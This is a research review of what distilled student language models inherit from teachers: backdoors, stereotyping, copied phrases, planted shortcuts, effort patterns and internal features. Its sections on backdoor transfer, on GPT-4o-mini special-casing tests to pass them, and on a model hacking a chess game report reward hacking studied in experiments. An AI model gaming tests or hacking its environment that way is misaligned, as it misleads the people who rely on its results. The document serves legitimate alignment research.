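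Whether a student inherited a harder skill depended on how it was trained. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text about other things learned only the format of those outputs, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token predicted 38% of the variation in them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes the same pattern for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Students trained on text inherited little of a teacher's triggered refusals, while students trained on probabilities could inherit substantially more. Matching probabilities, as Meta did in pre-training Muse Glimmer, may therefore pass on more of what a teacher has learned than SFT on traces does.

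Reinforcement learning avoids this only if no model grades the responses. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained with GRPO acquired traits from a language model that judged their responses, even though they never saw anything the judge wrote. A program that checks whether an answer equals 24 has no such traits to pass on, but many developers also have models do some of the scoring, as Alibaba did for QwQ-32B.

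### Distilled models and stereotypes

Most comparisons of distilled models use only one teacher. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events. With neutral instructions, distilled models gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time and instruction-tuned models 4.91%, while toxicity was similar. On a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the safety score was 80% for instruction-tuned models and 20% for distilled ones.

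This design can't show that the teacher caused the stereotyping. That would require students with the same base model but different teachers, and preferably a measurement of how often each teacher stereotypes. Kini and colleagues' results suggest that stereotyping can increase without a teacher, because the models trained with GRPO had the largest increase. A separate group, trained with SFT on reasoning traces, stereotyped in only 4.46% of responses to neutral prompts, but its toxicity score was 41.9%, against 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models. Distillation is usually SFT too, so the distilled models and this group had similar training but opposite problems. The particular models, data or teachers must matter, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

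The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek's 7B student, for example, didn't start from an instruction-tuned model, so if it is compared with one, part of the difference may be good behaviour that the student never had.

Training alone can have effects of this size. Tang and Yen tried supervised fine-tuning on safety data to remedy the harm-accepting trait, but it reduced harm avoidance in every student they tested. In one student taught by the original teacher, the harm-avoidance rate fell from 45.6% to about 3%. Someone who tested only the finished model might wrongly attribute the low rate to a harm-accepting teacher.

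### Phrases that make sense only for the teacher

Some inherited behaviour is easier to trace because it has no use in the student's situation. The clearest examples come from on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which has also seen a correct solution, scores each token the student writes. Access to the solution is supposed to let the model give useful feedback on its own attempts.

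*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie et al., 2026) found that giving the teacher a solution made it much better at solving problems but not at teaching. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems from the question alone, 95.9% with the full solution and 99.4% with a plan of the solution. But students trained by a teacher with either kind of help scored 56% on AIME 2025, down from 66% before training. The drop is about three problems on a 30-problem exam, so it may partly be chance.

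At test time, the students sometimes referred to "the given solution", although they had seen only the question. They had copied the phrase from the teacher, which had a solution to consult. Without one, the students could imitate this useful step but could not carry it out.

To find out where such phrases come from, the researchers looked at tokens where teacher and student strongly disagreed. About 3% of tokens accounted for more than half of the total disagreement. In a separate test, they gave the teacher a private outline of the solution and let it continue writing from points of strong disagreement. Within 16 tokens, the continuations contained 64 phrases that suggested a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 explicit references to the outline. Much of the strongest feedback therefore pushed the student toward text that only someone with the outline could write.

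Du, Xie and colleagues don't report how often the students mentioned a solution, or whether they failed more often when they did. The phrase is good evidence that the students copied, but not that copying caused the lower scores.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even plainer case. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on, and the student was the same model with thinking off. When thinking is off, the prompt already contains an empty, closed thinking section, but the student still wrote another closing marker in up to 69.9% of responses. The untrained model and models trained with GRPO never did this, and students of a teacher with thinking off did so in at most 6.7% of responses.

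The text before the marker was useful, although the marker itself was not. Students often reasoned at length, wrote the marker and then gave a tidy solution, as the model does with thinking on. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B students on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. Before training, their average accuracy was 19.3%.

| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
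|---|---|---|
| Correct solution to the same problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Showing the teacher the right solution worked no better than showing it the wrong one, and showing it no solution worked best. The improvement came almost entirely from the teacher's thinking mode and required little new ability, since the untrained model scored 63.1% with thinking on. These students learned to use a way of reasoning that the model already had, and picked up a meaningless marker with it. A copied mannerism is therefore poor evidence that a student learned only the mannerism.

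Adhinarta and colleagues tested a related method in which the teacher sees a successful attempt at the same programming problem. Students trained this way seem to have learned solutions to particular problems. Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points on the problems it trained on but lost 2.5 points on new ones, whereas training with GRPO led to a 3.7-point gain on new ones.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

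The most direct way to test whether students inherit shortcuts would be to plant a known shortcut in a large reasoning model, train a student on the model's correct traces, and give the student problems where the shortcut fails. No published experiment appears to do exactly this, but several come close.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to take a shortcut, then removed every successful use of it from the training data (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect one. It wrote such code 28% of the time. They then collected 146 responses with honest solutions, checking them with a language model and some by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind,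 the trained model cheated significantly more often than it had before training.

A likely reason is that half of the traces mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model notes that a test expects the wrong minimum of three numbers and considers a workaround, but decides to write the correct function first. The final program doesn't cheat, so a filter that checks only the program keeps the trace, and the student learns to consider cheating. DeepSeek's filter would also keep such traces.

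The same traces also increased cheating in GPT-4o, so the result doesn't depend entirely on teacher and student being the same model. In two GPT-4.1 models that already cheated a lot, the traces reduced cheating, but by less than training with the original instruction left in place did. The experiment isn't an ideal test, because GPT-4o-mini is not a large reasoning model and its shortcut came from an instruction. Azarbal and colleagues also didn't train a student on the programs alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traces were responsible.

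Dubiński and colleagues also planted a shortcut, but in a teacher that then generated number sequences for training students. They steered the teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from normal or randomly steered teachers. This is good evidence that the tendency came from the teacher, though the teacher and student shared a base model and the student learned to match token probabilities.

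The closest experiment on false clues in training questions comes from image recognition. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled large image classifiers into small ones that had to recognise five kinds of wading bird. They put a handwritten digit in the corner of the training images, always a 0 for spoonbills, a 1 for flamingos and so on, but the digits in the test images were random. The table shows accuracy when every image had a digit. Guessing would give 20%.

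| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on the teacher's outputs | Student trained with SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 | 98.4% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViTB16 | 99.6% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

The teachers ignored the digits, so the students can't have inherited the shortcut from them. The students learned it because the digit was an easy way to predict the teacher's answer. SubDistill prevented much of the damage by also training the student to match the teacher's internal activations. The student can't match the teacher's representation of a bird by relying on the digit alone.

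A reasoning trace might provide similar protection by showing the steps as well as the answer, but not automatically. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial arithmetic traces, with no teacher model. The models skipped steps more often on problems that contained a number directly correlated with the solution.

A full test would need to separate inherited shortcuts from ones that imitation creates. In the earlier example, the faulty teacher multiplies whenever it sees the word "each", so keeping only its correct answers removes every question that requires division. A student trained on a sound teacher's answers to the remaining questions could learn the same shortcut. The invented results below show how comparing three students with the same base model could separate the two causes.

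| Teacher | Training questions with "each" | Wrong multiplications on new division questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Multiplication and division | 5% |
| Sound | Multiplication only | 40% |
| Faulty | Multiplication only | 70% |

In this example, the one-sided questions add 35 points without any fault in the teacher, and the faulty teacher adds another 30. Training a fourth copy with RLVR on the multiplication-only questions would show how much of the shortcut appears without any teacher.

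## Inside the student: effort, features and circuits

A student can give the same answers as its teacher but reach them differently, and accuracy alone can't show this. To find such differences, researchers have compared how much models write on each problem, which features appear in their internal activations, and which components perform a given computation. One study found that DeepSeek's students match their effort to a problem's difficulty less well than R1 does. But the study based its measure of difficulty on people, and a student can reason well without finding the same problems hard as people do.

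### Trace length and human response times

In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported that large reasoning models write longer traces on problems that take people longer to solve. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed volunteers to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the models' thinking, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this pattern survives distillation. The title's first phrase comes from a Chinese story about someone who tries to copy the way people walk in Handan, fails, and forgets how he used to walk. Hu, Peng and colleagues think roughly the same thing happens to distilled students.

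They tested 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's six distilled students, and six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families as the students. The 448 problems covered six tasks: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations between items, and everyday judgments about causes. Between 24 and 310 people had done each task. For each model and task, the measure of alignment is the correlation

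$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT)$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens the model wrote on a problem and $RT$ is the average human response time. The table gives averages for each group.

| Models | Correlation with response times | Profile similarity to people | Profile similarity to R1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | | 97.2% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 85.7% |
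| Distilled | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 90.0% |

The distilled students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, but their effort corresponded less closely to how difficult humans found the problems. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate thinking stage, the correlation between effort and human difficulty was 0.56.

The two profile columns come from what Hu and colleagues call a representational similarity analysis. It uses only trace lengths, not the internal activations that the name usually implies. For each model, they took the logarithm of every length, subtracted the task's average and divided by the task's standard deviation. A model that writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on three problems gets the same scores (−1.22, 0 and 1.22) as one that writes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, because only relative length counts. They joined these scores into one profile per model, did the same for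 human response times, and correlated the profiles.

The students' lengths had about the same overall distribution as R1's, but the long and short outputs fell on different problems. In an extreme case, a teacher would write 300 tokens on an easy problem and 900 on a hard one, and its student would do the reverse. The students' profiles, meaning how their lengths varied from problem to problem, were also slightly less like R1's than the instruction-tuned models' were, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

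### A multiplier that can't explain the drop

To explain the lower correlation, Hu and colleagues propose a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which a student writes about 2.44 times as much as its instruction-tuned counterpart regardless of a problem's complexity. But a constant multiplier wouldn't change the correlation, because multiplying every length by 2.44 raises the logarithm of each length by the same amount. If the law held for each problem, the students' correlation would still be 0.53.

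The figure of 2.44 is the slope of a line fitted to average tokens divided by accuracy, not a ratio of lengths. Suppose an instruction-tuned model averages 200 tokens with 50% accuracy, and a student averages 800 tokens with 80% accuracy. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives 400 and 1,000, a ratio of 2.5, although the student writes four times as much. Because the calculation uses averages, it also can't show how a student responds to the difficulty of individual problems.

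The drop in correlation therefore needs another explanation, and part of it may be a difference in measurement. Hu and colleagues counted only the students' thinking, but they counted the instruction-tuned models' whole responses, which often restate the question. Longer questions take people longer to read and tend to produce longer restatements, which could raise the instruction-tuned models' correlation without any extra reasoning.

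The students' response lengths may also have been noisy. The experiment used one response per problem and always took the most likely next token, a setting that DeepSeek had warned makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves. Random repetition weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. Suppose a student's underlying correlation with human response times were 0.64, the same as R1's, but only 28% of the variation in its log lengths were systematic. The measured correlation would then be 0.64 × √0.28, or 0.34. Sampling each problem several times would show how much of the variation is noise.

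The comparison with instruction-tuned models is also not a before-and-after test, because only one of the six students, the 70B Llama model, started from an instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the students as falling below their "pre-distillation baselines".

### Human effort as a yardstick

Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, not imitation. R1 is their only model with its kind of training, and it is far larger than any of the students, so the effects of training and size are hard to separate.

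In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, two of the same researchers (Hu and Wang, 2026) used the same six tasks to test smaller reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as trained with RLVR. Trace length correlated with human response times on every task, so the pattern isn't confined to one very large model. But the average correlation was only about 0.52, almost the same as for the instruction-tuned models in the earlier study. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning is what makes a model's effort human-like.

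It would be fairer to compare QwQ-32B with DeepSeek's distilled 32B student, because they share a base model. Wang reports in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that de Varda and colleagues' public release already includes data for one of them, QwQ-32B.

Wang also found a difference between people and reasoning models that the correlation doesn't show. People who solved a given coloured-grid puzzle had generally spent longer on it than people who got it wrong, but reasoning models that got a puzzle wrong had generally written more than those that solved it. QwQ-32B differed from people more than R1 did. A model can therefore write more on the problems that people find hard without using the extra text as people use extra time.

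Resemblance to people is not a measure of good reasoning. Carrying a digit slows people down, but a model that has learned to add with carries in one step does not need to write more for those sums. The distilled students also have difficulty with different tasks than people do. The 1.5B student got 96.4% of the sums in digits right, about the same as people did, but only 47.2% of the everyday causal judgments, where people scored 81.6% and R1 88.9%. A sensible distribution of its effort should therefore differ from both people's and R1's.

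It would be better to compare the student's effort with how difficult each problem is for the student itself. Researchers could have it answer each problem many times without reasoning, then check whether it reasons at greater length on the problems it often got wrong. If so, it would be allocating effort well, regardless of how closely the length of its reasoning correlates with human response times.

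The extra text also may not help models solve these tasks. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and, in one condition, removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models write more on harder problems because their training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations.

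That explanation does not easily fit DeepSeek's students. They learned from R1's demonstrations, so they should have picked up the pattern at least as strongly as any other model. Perhaps the six tasks were too unlike their training data, or noise in their output lengths hid the pattern.

Hu and Wang reply that trace length follows small differences in difficulty. They compared easier and harder kinds of sum, such as sums without and with carrying, and the harder kind had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Only 16 of these comparisons were distinct, each repeated at three settings for reasoning effort, and the settings hardly changed trace length on arithmetic. Still, in 15 of the 16, the harder kind had longer traces at every setting, which makes it unlikely that the models were just writing a standard amount of text.

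### Features that appear after distillation

Trace length is still a property of a model's output. To compare what happens inside two models, researchers can look at their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a step where the model checks its work.

A crosscoder finds features in two models at once. It is a small network that reads the activations of both models, $a_A$ and $a_B$, on the same text, and learns to rebuild them from one shared list of features:

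$$f = \text{ReLU}(E_A a_A + E_B a_B + b), \qquad \hat{a}_A = D_A f + c_A, \qquad \hat{a}_B = D_B f + c_B$$

Here $f$ lists how active each feature is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the matrices $E$ and $D$ convert between activations and features. A penalty limits how many features are active at once. Column $k$ of $D_A$ is the vector that feature $k$ adds to model A's activation, and column $k$ of $D_B$ does the same for model B. If only model B uses the feature, the penalty pushes its vector in model A toward zero.

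Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used crosscoders to compare DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B students with their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens, half from R1's traces and half from general text. To find features that belong mainly to the student, they calculated

$$s_k = \frac{\lVert D_{B,k} \rVert}{\lVert D_{A,k} \rVert + \lVert D_{B,k} \rVert}$$

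where A is the base model and B is the student. A feature with a vector of length 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the student gets 0.9, while one that both use equally gets 0.5. Most features were close to 0.5. Those near 1 included features that were active when the model doubted a step or verified a result, often around the word "Wait".

In the first of two interventions, Baek and Tegmark switched off features that were stronger in the student and often active at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The student became less likely to write those words, which shows that the features affect what it writes. The base model hardly changed, but this is less informative because the features were selected for having shorter vectors there, so removing them was bound to change it less.

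The second intervention was steering, or adding a feature's vector to the activations while the model writes. Adding one feature made a student repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5−1?" Adding another, related to drawing conclusions, made it more direct. When asked to continue the sequence 16, 32, 48, the unsteered student found the answer, 64, then raised the possibility that the rule was multiplication. The steered student identified the constant difference of 16, added it to 48 and stopped.

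So distillation gave the students internal features that can trigger habits found in R1's traces. These experiments don't establish whether the habits help, because Baek and Tegmark tested the features' effect on words and on a few sample responses, not on accuracy. They also compared each student only with its base model, not with R1 or a model trained by RLVR. Researchers could train a crosscoder on QwQ-32B and the distilled 32B student to look for features that only one of the two training methods produces.

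### Hesitation without the ability

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, did measure accuracy, and found that some students had learned the habits but become worse at mathematics. They cite another 2026 study, which found that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words inserted into ordinary text. They examined how training had changed the students' weights instead of relying on such features.

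Their teachers were blends of a reasoning model with weights $\theta_R$ and a short-answer model with weights $\theta_I$:

$$\theta_T = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's solutions get shorter, and at some point the teacher almost entirely stops thinking before it answers. Kim and colleagues made three such series of teachers and used them to train three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They kept only problems that every teacher in a series had solved, so the training sets within a series contained the same problems and differed only in how the solutions were written.

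The students were trained with LoRA, and the small addition it made to each layer's weights could change the model's activations along only 16 directions. Students whose teachers still thought shared five to eight of these directions, which were mostly missing from students whose teachers had stopped thinking.

If $\Delta W$ is the addition to a layer and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, then

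$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

is the same addition without them. The table shows what removing them did to students of the unblended reasoning models, averaged over the nine pairings of teacher series and student. "Markers" are words such as "wait" and "recheck", per 1,000 words. Accuracy is on 200 problems from MATH-500.

| Student | Markers | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
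| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on long reasoning | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Long responses cut to the same length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Trained on short answers | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Training on long reasoning halved the students' accuracy. Removing the shared directions restored most of the loss, while cutting the responses short restored much less. However, removing the directions added no skill and may mostly have undone the training, since in two of the three series the edited students scored within 1.3 points of their accuracy before training.

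Kim and colleagues also tried the reverse and added the shared directions to students trained on short answers. At twice the normal strength, these students began to hesitate and reconsider in their first 300 words, but they rarely finished. The share of completed responses fell from 83–95% to 0.1–13.5%, depending on the series.

The evidence that these directions are special is weaker. Removing the shared directions from the addition eliminated about 96% of the markers, but removing random directions of the same total size eliminated 71% to 96% on average. Thinking and length also declined together in most of the teachers, so it is hard to tell which one the directions represent.

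This is the clearest example so far of a student learning the style of reasoning without gaining its benefit. However, the students were very small and trained on at most 2,261 problems, and such students often do badly when trained on so few long traces.

### Attention to pivotal sentences

Some sentences in a trace influence what follows more than others. A sentence that sets or changes the plan can redirect the whole solution, while a routine calculation often carries out a plan already made. If a student learns its teacher's reasoning, the same sentences should be influential for the student too.

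Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested this using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some of the components that carry out attention, called attention heads, repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. The researchers located these heads in a teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, and in a student, Llama-3.2-3B. They then fed 128 of the teacher's traces to both models and scored each sentence by how much attention it received through those heads from text several sentences later.

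| Measure of agreement | MATH, before distillation | MATH, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences in both models' top fives divided by the number in either. If the lists share two sentences, they contain eight different sentences in total, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. If they share three, it is 3/7, or 0.43. The increase in the table therefore means that the lists share about half a sentence more, out of five.

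Hartman and colleagues infer that the student inherits the teacher's pivotal sentences. But the two models largely agreed on which sentences were pivotal before distillation, presumably because the text makes some sentences more important to any reader. Their agreement increased slightly afterward, which could be because the student inherited the teacher's reasoning or just because it adapted to this kind of text. Training a second student on another teacher's traces of the same problems would help separate these explanations.

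The result also seems to conflict with the trace-length study, in which distilled students resembled R1 slightly less than the instruction-tuned models did. But Hartman and colleagues gave both models the same finished trace to read, whereas the trace-length study measured how much each model wrote on its own. A student could identify the important steps in a teacher's solution yet fail to take such steps at the right points in its own.

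### One circuit lost and another kept

The most detailed way to compare a student with its teacher is to trace a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) did this in *What Survives Distillation?* for GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019, and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. Both models are much older than large reasoning models. DistilGPT-2 started with the weights of every other GPT-2 layer, then learned to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities on ordinary text, without any reasoning traces.

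The first circuit completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". Early heads detect that John appears twice, later ones suppress that name, and the last ones copy the remaining name, Mary. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the repeated one in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2, the student, did so in 35.2%. None of the student's heads performed the copying step.

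Guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time, so the student was systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student may favour whichever name appears more often. If so, it lost a procedure and used a shortcut that the teacher didn't use.

The second circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The student did this nearly as well as GPT-2, with 87.3% accuracy against 94.0%. In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 attends to the starting year. A head in layer 4 of the student does almost the same, and the two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945.

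Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively moving the computation to a shallower layer. A simpler explanation is that the computation was already in that layer when distillation began. The student started with copies of GPT-2's layers, its layer 4 is the natural counterpart of GPT-2's layer 9, and the two heads have the same number within their layers. Checking the student's weights before distillation would show which explanation is right.

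They propose that a circuit survives distillation if its essential steps fit into the student's depth. Two circuits in one pair of models can't establish that. DeepSeek's students also started out differently, as complete models with their own circuits rather than cut-down copies of R1. Training on traces could have changed those circuits or only how often the students used them.
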